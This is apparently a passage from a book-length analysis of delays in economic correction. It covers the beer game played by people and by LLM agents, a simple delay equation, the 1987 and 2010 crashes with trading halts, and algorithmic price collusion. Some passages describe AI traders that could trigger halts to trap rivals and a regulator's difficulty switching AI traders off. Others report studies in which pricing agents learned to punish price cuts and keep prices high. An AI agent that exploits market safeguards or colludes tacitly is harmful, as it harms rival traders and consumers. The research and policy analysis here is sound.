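In one typical game, capacity rose above 1,600 units, and the player then ordered nothing for years and let capacity fall too far. The score was the average gap between capacity and demand. The best possible score was 19. Players averaged 591, or 432 without one disastrous game, and the best player scored 78. Ideal play would have settled the economy within five turns, but only four people settled it within 36.

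Sterman then simulated the average player's decisions in an economy where orders for capacity did not affect demand, and they worked well. The players were running something large enough to move the whole economy with a method that suits a small firm, whose orders hardly change the market. A government or central bank is also large enough to move the whole economy.

### Training, rewards and better information

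Carelessness is probably not the main cause. The beer game players bet $1 each, and the winning team took the pot. Larger prizes might have made them concentrate harder, but Sterman cites experiments on other decisions in which higher rewards did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse.

Donald Broadbent and Ben Aston (1978) had people manage a model of the British economy. With enough practice, the participants controlled it better, although they could hardly explain it any better than before. Sterman argues that people learn most about delays when the results come quickly. A teenager who drinks too much finds out by the next morning, but a property developer who builds too much may not find out for years. A manager may change jobs before seeing the results of a decision.

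Diana Wu and Elena Katok (2006) found that training players individually improved a team's results in the beer game only if the players could also talk and share what they had learned.

Better information does more to reduce the swings in orders, but it does not eliminate them. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players how likely each level of customer demand was, and the swings persisted. The swings shrank when players could also see one another's stocks. When other researchers repeated this comparison at two American universities, the improvement was clear at one but too small to distinguish from chance at the other.

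Players struggle partly because they can't predict their partners. Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman (2014) found that orders swung even when customer demand never changed and every player knew it. The swings were smaller when players could be sure how their partners would behave, or when they started with extra stock. AI agents could reduce the swings if they behaved more consistently than people.

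### AI agents in the beer game

AI agents don't yet behave that consistently. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put a language model in each of the four positions and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. Chains run by an older model, GPT-4o mini, cost roughly twice as much as the students' chains. Chains run by GPT-5 mini cost 33% less than the students', and those run by Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cost 77% less. The best arrangement, which combined Qwen-3 4B with shared data and a spending limit, cut costs by 80%.

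These are averages over 30 runs of exactly the same game, and the runs differed a lot.

| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may order 8 cases in one run and 10 in another. These small differences grew as they passed up the chain and as the weeks went on. This effect, which Long and colleagues call the agent bullwhip, appeared even when customers bought four cases every week. Asking the model for 100 answers and taking the most common one did not help, because the main problem was a poor ordering policy. Among other errors, the agents overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected beer already on its way, as people do.

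A spending limit worked much better. When Long and colleagues capped total spending at twice customer demand, the worst run for Qwen-3 4B cost 45% less, and the typical variation between runs fell from 26% of the average cost to 12%. A cap avoids the delay of a correction because it is in place before an agent overreacts. But whoever sets the cap has to know roughly what demand will be, and a cap that is too tight would also stop agents from responding to a real shortage.

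Training a single model on the experience of all four positions did better still. It cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost to 952 and its worst run to 1,353, although each agent still saw only its own part of the chain when it played. Training a separate model for each position, to reduce only that position's costs, gave worse results than no training. This is worrying because competing companies would normally train their agents separately. They have little reason to pay for agents that reduce their suppliers' costs, and they may be unwilling to share the data.

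In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek and GPT agents amplified orders and gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received, although their orders were less erratic than people's. A similar conflict between the parts and the whole appeared when one agent above the retailer got a stronger reasoning model. Its own costs fell, but the chain's total costs rose. The agent reacted more skilfully to the local information it had, but that information was still distorted.

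Sharing stock and backlog figures reduced the swings in all the chains that Jiang and colleagues tested. Long and colleagues found that sharing current customer demand helped agents, but stock figures helped little and often made the swings worse. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of it helped weaker models but distracted stronger ones. The two studies used different models, instructions and patterns of demand, so it is unclear which result is more general. A regulator that wanted to steady a market by publishing more data would need to test the effect on the agents used in that market.

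Results also depend on how developers build an agent around the model. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent only the retailer's job, while fixed formulas ran the rest of the chain. One method had several copies of the model discuss each decision. Of the nine methods tested, it had the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3, at about 19,400, and the highest with GPT-4.1, at about 54,700.

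Newer models may avoid many of these errors, since GPT-5 mini was already a large improvement on GPT-4o mini. The result on separate training is less likely to disappear with better models, because it comes from each agent's objective. A perfectly competent agent that minimised its own firm's costs could still pass larger swings in orders on to its suppliers.

### How much delay a correction can tolerate

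A player who counts the beer they have ordered but not yet received can cope with a four-week delay. But drift, unlike the shortage in the beer game, might grow by itself, for example because companies that profit from automation invest in more of it. A simple equation shows what delay does in that case.

Let x measure how far an economy has drifted. Left alone, it grows at rate a. An institution pushes back with strength k, but the push it delivers today depends on how large the drift was at an earlier time, τ months ago:

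dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

The left side is the speed at which drift is changing now. Without a delay, any k larger than a would shrink the drift to zero. The delay means k can also be too large, because when the drift reaches zero, the institution is still delivering the push it chose when the drift was larger, which carries the drift past zero. If k is large enough, each overshoot is bigger than the last.

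The upper limit on k is the point at which x swings forever without growing or shrinking. Such a swing has the form x = cos(ωt), where ω is its speed. Substituting this into the equation gives two conditions:

k·cos(ωτ) = a

k·sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing the second by the first, and then both sides by ωτ, gives:

tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (aτ)

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is always larger than the angle in radians, so the left side is above 1 and there is a solution only if a·τ is below 1. The lowest workable k is a. As a·τ approaches 1, the highest workable k falls towards a, and at 1 no strength of correction works.

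Anything that grows at rate a doubles every 0.693/a, so the longest tolerable delay, 1/a, is about 1.44 doubling times. If drift doubles every 12 months, the limit is about 17 months. Well before the delay reaches that limit, the range of correction strengths that work becomes narrow.

| Delay | Strengths that work, as multiples of a |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 to 8.4 |
| 6 months | 1 to 3.9 |
| 8.7 months | 1 to 2.5 |
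| 12 months | 1 to 1.7 |
| 15 months | 1 to 1.2 |
| Over 17.3 months | none |

With a delay of 8.7 months, half the limit, drift grows by 65% before the first correction arrives. If k is 0.9 times a, drift keeps growing but takes nearly six years to double. If k is 3 times a, the economy swings from too much drift to too much correction and back about every three and a half years, and each swing is about 80% larger than the one before. During these swings, officials would find it hard to tell whether they were doing too little or too much.

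Economists owe this kind of analysis largely to A. W. Phillips, who trained as an electrical engineer before he plotted the Phillips curve. In two papers on stabilisation policy, in 1954 and 1957, he applied control theory from engineering to government spending and taxes. He showed that a policy that would steady an economy if it acted quickly could cause cycles if it acted slowly, and that governments could sometimes reduce the cycles by also responding to how fast the economy was changing.

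The equation suggests that when the delay is too long, an institution can regain control either by acting sooner or by slowing the drift, which makes the same delay tolerable. Stock exchanges slow the drift when they automatically halt trading after a sharp fall. If AI agents made an economy change twice as fast, institutions would have to act in half the time to keep the same margin for error.

### Forecasts, and the limits of the model

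With a good forecast, an official who has only old figures could estimate the current drift and respond to that. The official would take the last known drift, add the growth since then, and subtract the effect of corrections already on their way. If the forecast were perfect, correction could work at any delay, although the drift would still grow until the first correction arrived. The careful factory manager in the beer game did part of this calculation. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes how engineers use similar predictors to estimate a machine's current state from late measurements.

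But forecast errors matter more as the delay grows. Suppose drift doubles every 12 months and officials believe it doubles every 15. Without correction, their estimate of the drift is about 10% too low after 8.7 months, 24% after two years and 34% after three. The error may be larger if agents change their behaviour in response to the correction, because past data then give the wrong growth rate, as Lucas warned.

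The equation is also much simpler than an economy. It has one variable, while drift could involve wages, energy prices and political influence, each growing at its own rate. Growth would eventually slow as resources ran short. Real policies also take effect gradually, not all at once after a fixed delay. If a rate rise had its whole effect after 29 months, interest rates could stabilise only drift that took more than 20 months to double. Part of the effect comes sooner, so the true limit is less strict.

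There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents follow such an equation. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) tested a similar rule on language models estimating numbers. A program calculated each correction from the error in an earlier answer and told the agents to follow it. The agents passed on the delayed correction, some more exactly than others. Because the program imposed the rule, the experiment doesn't show how agents would behave if they checked facts for themselves.

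Laboratory players have minutes to decide and no staff, while a central bank has hundreds of economists and records of every rate change, so it is unlikely to overlook its own recent decisions. Sterman makes the same point about companies, whose managers know what they have ordered. He suspects that firms instead overlook what their rivals have started, since each developer or chip maker knows only its own projects. US industrial data from 1947 to 1987 fit this explanation. Output of raw materials varied by about 10% around its trend and output of consumer goods by about 6%, with materials lagging by three to four months. Other causes could produce the same pattern.

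Institutions could make a similar mistake together. Suppose three regulators see the same drift, with a delay of 8.7 months, and each responds with a strength of 1.2 times a. Any one alone would bring the drift under control. Their combined response is 3.6 times a, well above the limit of 2.5, and causes growing swings. To avoid this, each would have to account for corrections the others had already ordered but that had not yet taken effect.

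## The crashes of 1987 and 2010: automated trading and trading halts

A stock exchange can stop trading within seconds, much faster than a central bank can act. American exchanges adopted automatic halts after 19 October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. On 6 May 2010, a five-second halt came at the bottom of a crash that had taken a few minutes.

In both crashes, automated rules made traders sell more as others sold. Trading halts have worked best when there were buyers who needed time to return, and badly when traders expected a halt to keep them from trading.

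### How falling prices caused more selling in 1987

Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. They followed a formula for selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. Selling low and buying high loses money, but funds accepted those losses as a kind of insurance premium.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. A simple formula is to hold shares worth three times the amount above that floor, which is $60 million, and keep the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the fund $94 million. The fund is now only $14 million above its floor, so it sells $12 million of shares to bring its holding down to $42 million.

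One fund can do this without affecting the market. But according to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, written by a member of the official inquiry's staff, investors were protecting between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares in this way by October 1987. Their sales pushed prices down, and the formulas then called for more sales. If each one-point fall causes enough selling to push prices down by another m points, the total is:

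total fall = initial fall / (1 − m)

An initial fall of 4% becomes 8% when m is 0.5 and 20% when m is 0.8. The value of m rises when more money follows the formula. It also rises when buyers become scarce, even if no fund changes its strategy.

From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, share prices fell by about 10% after bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers. After such a fall, a typical formula required funds to sell a fifth of their shares, or $12 billion of the $60 billion they held. They had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening, so they started Monday with a large backlog of shares to sell. Other investors expected these sales and tried to sell first.

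The inquiry by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, found that a few institutions did much of Monday's selling. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the whole market. A few mutual funds sold about $900 million of shares. The Dow Jones index fell by 508 points that day, or 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

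Insurers often sold futures because this was quicker than selling hundreds of different shares. When futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, other traders bought futures and sold shares to profit from the difference. This spread the selling to the New York Stock Exchange. After midday, the exchange's automated order system was no longer useful for these trades. The link between futures and share prices broke down, and both markets nearly went into freefall.

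Over four trading days, American shares lost about $1 trillion, although only 3% of them changed hands. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer had assumed it could always find buyers near the current price, which was true only while the others weren't selling too. The Fed helped to restore confidence by making sure money was available, and no clearing house or major bank defaulted. Congress's audit office, the GAO (1988), noted that the Dow finished 1987 higher than it started.

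Portfolio insurance probably explains the speed of the American crash better than its origin. Richard Roll (1988) found that shares fell by more than 20% in October 1987 in 19 of the 23 national markets he studied, and most of those countries had little portfolio insurance.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

A joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructs the 2010 "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes the report's summary.

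By 2:30 p.m., worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow down by about 2.5%. The value of orders waiting to buy the E-mini, a popular futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account.

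High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold a position for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

These firms were also trading heavily with one another, and the selling program sold faster in response to the extra volume. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000 because computers were passing the same contracts back and forth, the program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even though no new investor wanted to buy.

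In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Waiting buy orders dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard applies when the orders about to execute would move the price too far. For the E-mini, the limit was then six index points, or about half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to find a single opening price, as it does each morning. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

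A second crisis hit individual shares. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell them had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms returned to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could cover only some of their usual shares.

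With these buyers gone, some orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

Pausing trading was sensible for each firm but harmful when many did it at once. A firm that pauses on its own withdraws its buy orders while everyone else's sell orders remain. When an exchange halts trading, it stops both buying and selling, which gives buyers time to return before the next sale.

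### Disputes about the cause

Not everyone accepted that one sale caused the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that, early in the investigation, regulators singled out a firm that had only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. The press identified the firm as Waddell & Reed, which, according to MarketWatch, said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, several market participants said the firm's sale was not the cause.

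They have a point. The program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising quickly, so the sale can't have been enough to cause a crash on its own. But the program had already sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, when hardly any buyers were left, so it probably made the fall much worse.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records that linked each E-mini trade to an account. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders are quick to take the last few orders at a price that is about to change. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of all sales that accepted a waiting buyer's price, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop.

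In the later, published version, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price moves in about the same way during the crash as on the days before. The 16 high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. An AI agent could therefore pass every test in calm markets, behave exactly the same way in a crash, and still make the crash worse.

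In 2015 US prosecutors blamed a different trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London. They charged him with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, to mislead others about demand. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. After five years, investigators with detailed records still hadn't settled what caused the 36-minute crash, but the exchange's safeguard had worked without anyone knowing the cause.

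### How halts and price limits work

The market-wide halts did not trigger in the 2010 crash, because they required the Dow to fall by 10%. Regulators have since lowered the thresholds. American exchanges now stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

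Individual shares have price limits as well. For most large companies, a share may not trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If its best quotes stay at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. These limits would have prevented the one-penny trades of 2010.

Trading halts can cause trouble when too many shares stop at once. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* describes how the E-mini reached its own 5% limit before the stock market opened on 24 August 2015. Nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds followed that day. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't buy or sell those shares to close the gap. The same kind of link between markets had also failed in 1987.

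### March 2020 and January 2016

The American market-wide trading halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. China introduced its own version in January 2016 and kept it for four trading days.

| | United States, March 2020 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 5% move, 15 minutes |
| Second halt | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 7% move, rest of the day |
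| Days with a first halt | 4 | 2 |
| Days with a second halt | 0 | 2 |

A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the American halts had calmed trading without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rules, but prices never reached the second threshold, which is some evidence for their conclusion. The halts did not end the decline, though. On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. It reached its lowest point on 23 March, the day the Fed promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary and announced new lending to companies. The halts gave traders 15 minutes to think on each of the four days, but the economic policies of the Fed and Congress probably did much more to turn the market.

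In China, share prices hit the first threshold on the afternoon of 4 January, which paused trading. They hit the second within about ten minutes of trading resuming, and the market closed for the day. On 7 January they hit the first threshold less than 15 minutes after the market opened, and the second almost immediately after the pause. The regulator suspended the system that night.

China's securities regulator blamed the magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near a threshold because traders hurry to sell before trading stops. With the market down 6%, an investor in China had perhaps a minute to sell before being locked in until the next day, while an American investor risked only a 15-minute wait. The Chinese thresholds were also very close together for such a volatile market. But shareholders had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end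 of a ban on sales by large investors. Prices rose on the first day without the halts, then fell again for most of January.

### Research on the magnet effect

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a model that traders who expect a halt may sell earlier, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, a halt narrows the day's price range but makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold that triggers it.

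Evidence of a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied shares in Taiwan, where prices could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that hits its limit moves into an auction lasting a few minutes.

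A likely reason for the difference is that a Spanish trader who waits loses only a few minutes. If so, a short halt with a planned reopening should prompt less panic selling than one that might last all day. Kirilenko and colleagues also favoured short pauses followed by auctions, because these make traders wait for one another rather than race.

### How AI agents might exploit a halt

Brunnermeier accepts that halts have been useful in flash crashes, but he argues that AI traders would treat a halt as another rule to exploit. They could strengthen the magnet effect, trigger halts to trap their rivals, or take positions that profit when trading reopens.

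For example, suppose the market is down by 6.8% and an agent has already sold everything it wants to. A rival still has $500 million of shares to sell and owes money that afternoon. By selling a little more, the agent could push the fall to 7%, stop the rival from selling for 15 minutes, and offer to buy its shares cheaply in the reopening auction. A human trader could try this too, but an agent could work out in milliseconds how much it would need to sell.

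An exchange could make it harder for agents to trigger a trading halt deliberately by drawing each day's threshold at random between, say, 6.5% and 7.5%, and keeping it secret. Agents would then have to guess how much selling was necessary. But ordinary investors wouldn't know when trading would stop either, so some might sell earlier.

A halt also helps only if people can use the time. In 2010 the buyers returned once they had checked their data. Brunnermeier expects people to be more reluctant to buy after a fall they can't explain, and agents whose reasoning nobody understands could cause many such falls. Fifteen minutes might not be long enough to find out what caused one.

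### Could regulators switch AI traders off?

A more drastic response would be to shut down the AI traders and leave the market open for everyone else. Brunnermeier thinks this might make a crash worse. Automated firms supply most of the offers to buy and sell, so many buyers would disappear along with the sellers. The shutdown would also interrupt trades that protect firms from losses. For example, a dealer might buy $100 million of shares, planning to sell futures to offset the risk. If a regulator shut down the dealer's system between the two trades, the dealer would bear the full loss from any further fall in the shares, and might have to sell other assets to raise cash for its lenders.

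If the market depended completely on automated traders, a regulator might never dare to turn them off. Brunnermeier calls this the kill switch illusion. He proposes building a separate market in advance for slow, simple orders, where people trade without AI agents. Regulators could then shut the fast market down and let essential trading move to the slow one. The slow market would also keep people in practice at trading.

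This would cost money even in normal times, since splitting buyers and sellers between two markets makes it harder for them to find each other. The slow market would also have to cope with a sudden flood of orders, which the firms that returned to manual trading in 2010 couldn't do even with experienced staff. A slow market would need spare capacity and regular drills to do better.

It would also be hard to keep the fast and slow markets apart. The task force concluded that shares, futures and options were one market, and that much of the trouble in 1987 arose when its parts stopped working together. It recommended that regulators coordinate halts across all of them. If traders could move freely between a fast market and a slow one, they would carry a crash from one to the other within seconds. If they couldn't, the same share might have two very different prices. Brunnermeier's proposal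 therefore needs a barrier that regulators can open and close, and they would have to decide during a crash when to open it.

### Whether AI traders would all sell together

Rajan thinks the greatest danger may be AI systems that all act alike, and he gives portfolio insurance in 1987 as the precedent. He also says AI traders might buy when people panic.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this danger with simulated investors in a mutual fund. Such a fund can suffer something like a bank run. Suppose 100 investors each have $1 in a fund, and 50 of them ask for their money back. If the fund can sell its assets quickly only at a 20% discount, it must sell $62.50 of assets to pay them $50. That leaves $37.50 for the other 50 investors, or 75 cents each, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw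 first.

The paper *Ex Machina* simulated investors in a fund. Some were Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. They coordinated closely but withdrew their money too early and too often, which made the fund more fragile. Language models reasoned about the game, came closer to what economic theory predicts, and were less prone to runs. But they disagreed about what the others would do, which made their withdrawals harder to predict.

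This is evidence against the fear that AI traders will all run at once, but it compares language models with simpler algorithms. The comparison with people is less reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into a trading experiment in which human players usually create a bubble and a crash. The models mostly traded near the asset's true value, and their final results varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found more human-like habits and bubbles. It also found that researchers could change this behaviour a lot by changing the models' instructions.

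Traders who act alike can also steady a market. In a simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models all bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high. But these models could estimate the true value accurately. If many agents shared the same wrong estimate, they could push the price away from true value.

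*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) suggests that regulators would need to do more to protect a market than make sure firms use models from several companies. Its simulated market had 15 agents, five from each of three model families. The wording of a news item could change which families chose to trade, so the same 15 agents could behave like a varied group on one occasion and a uniform one on another. A better check would be to measure how varied the orders are, especially after bad news.

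### Why halts do not work on slow drift

A trading halt interrupts a fall that feeds on itself and gives people time to find out what is happening, bring in money or fix a faulty program. It does not change what traders want, so if they still want to sell after 15 minutes, prices will keep falling, as they did in March 2020.

Drift could last for years without triggering a trading halt. A market that lost 0.1% every trading day would fall by more than a fifth in a year without coming near the 7% one-day threshold. Share prices might not fall at all, since firms like the agent-run freight company described earlier could still be very profitable. Regulators could choose a different trigger, such as a fall in the share of national income paid to workers, but stopping the economy for 15 minutes would not reverse that fall, and stopping it for months would cut off food, power and wages. Someone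 would still have to change the taxes, rules or ownership causing the drift.

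## Pricing algorithms: enforcing competition law when no one agrees to collude

Competition law deals with sellers who keep prices too high for years. Most countries ban rival sellers from agreeing on prices, and courts usually need evidence of an agreement. Pricing software could make the law less effective, because in experiments programs have learned to keep prices high without being told to and without being able to communicate.

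American enforcers have not yet shown that they can deal with AI agents that reach high prices independently. So far they have acted mainly against a different practice, in which competing landlords gave their data to the same software company.

### Why courts ask for an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and charge the same high price. Either could cut its price by three cents to attract the other's customers, but the other would see the sign and match the cut within minutes. Both would then sell about as much as before at a lower price. If both owners realize this, they may keep their prices high without ever speaking, which economists call tacit collusion.

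The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Owners who meet and fix a price can go to prison, but owners who arrive at the same price separately have usually broken no law. One reason is that a court would struggle to write a useful order against them, because an owner can stop phoning a rival but can hardly ignore the rival's price on a sign across the road.

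Another reason is that people find it hard to sustain tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of early laboratory experiments in which tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four. Some later experiments found more of it among three or four people.

### Two programs that learned to punish price cuts

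Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and in every period both firms choose one of 15 prices at the same time. If each firm maximizes only its own profit for that period, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

The table uses their demand formula to show what the firms earn per period with 100 potential customers.

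| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A cuts to 1.60, B stays at 1.92 | 41 | 17 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |

Firm A gains about 7 in the period when it undercuts B. If B responds and both end up at the competitive price, A loses more than 11 in every period they stay there. Keeping the price high makes sense for A only if B is likely to respond.

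The programs that set the prices start out knowing none of this. They use Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as some of the simulated fund investors described earlier. Each program keeps a table of 3,375 estimates, one for every combination of last period's two prices and the price it could charge next. Each estimate is a guess at the long-run profit from that choice. After every period the program revises one estimate:

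new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so the program values profit one period later at 95% of the same profit now. Suppose the old estimate is 500, the firm earns 30, and the program's highest estimate for the next period is 520. The new estimate is 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 520), or 503.6. At first the program chooses prices at random, but over time it increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate.

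Across 1,000 sessions, the programs earned an average of 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make compared with competitive firms. On the table's scale, that is about 32 per firm. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period when both had been charging 1.78. The other program responded by dropping its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Both then raised their prices gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. The cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4%, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

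The most likely explanation for the high prices is that the programs punished price cuts. High prices alone would not show this, because programs that had learned badly might also charge them. But when Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that they could not punish a cut, the programs earned little more than competitive firms would. The effect was weaker with more competitors, but the programs still captured 64% of the extra profit with three firms and 56% with four.

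The main objection is that the programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices began to rise much sooner, and a company could train its program in a simulation first. This would help only partly, because the programs had learned to coordinate with one partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. The share then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

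The results also depend on how researchers design the programs. John Asker and colleagues (2023) found that just giving Q-learning programs the information that demand falls as prices rise could change the outcome substantially.

### Language models that avoid price wars

A language model needs no such training because it already contains a lot of information about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let GPT-4 run each firm in the same simulated market. Every period, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The researchers told it in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also an AI agent. Each run lasted only 300 periods.

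Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, both of which a lawyer reviewing them would probably have approved. They told the model in the first version to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and reminded it in the second that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 under the second version and were much higher under the first, sometimes above the monopoly level, with profits close to a monopolist's.

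Rewording the agents' instructions may not lower prices either. In theory, a firm that cares less about the future should worry less about retaliation and cut its price more readily. But when Fish and colleagues added to the instructions that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

Those notes may explain why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set prices again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by a similar amount. The replays also erased the agents' other notes, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the opposite results show that the content of the plans mattered.

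A newer model behaved similarly. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents given the first instructions charged 1.79 on average and earned about 27 per period, compared with 22 under competition and 34 under monopoly.

These markets are much simpler than real ones, with two firms, fixed costs and no new competitors. One result suggests that competition could limit the problem. When one firm used the first instructions and its competitor used the second, the competitor charged less and earned more. Firms therefore have some reason to choose the more competitive wording, although both firms in these runs still charged more than the competitive price.

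### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. For *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had detailed price records but did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station adjusted its prices and how quickly it reacted to competitors. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

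Comparing these stations with the rest could mislead, because an owner might buy the software when local business is changing for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made by the brands' headquarters. When a brand adopts the software across its network, each of its stations becomes more likely to use it, regardless of local conditions.

The 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reports that pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by 9%, but only at stations with a local competitor. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about 2 cents. The increase began roughly a year after both stations had adopted it.

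If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Software could also discourage price cuts by instantly matching them, without learning anything, but margins would then probably have risen sooner. The delay is consistent with programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other.

Assad and colleagues inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted pricing algorithms, and this is the study's weak point. They would have counted a station as an adopter if a new manager had started changing prices more often. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real effect, but something that changed both pricing habits and margins could create a false one. No direct evidence has emerged that any petrol brand or software company did anything anticompetitive.

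### When faster pricing helps customers

Banning pricing software would also remove some benefits. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, summarises the arguments made by the software's supporters. Landlords who use it adjust rents more quickly to market conditions, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also make collusion harder, because a firm that can predict a busy period has more to gain from undercutting the others.

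Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024) found that American apartment buildings using pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps than those without it. But rents were higher where more landlords used the software, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected buildings. A good remedy would let each landlord respond quickly to vacancies while making it harder for landlords to raise rents together.

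### The case against RealPage

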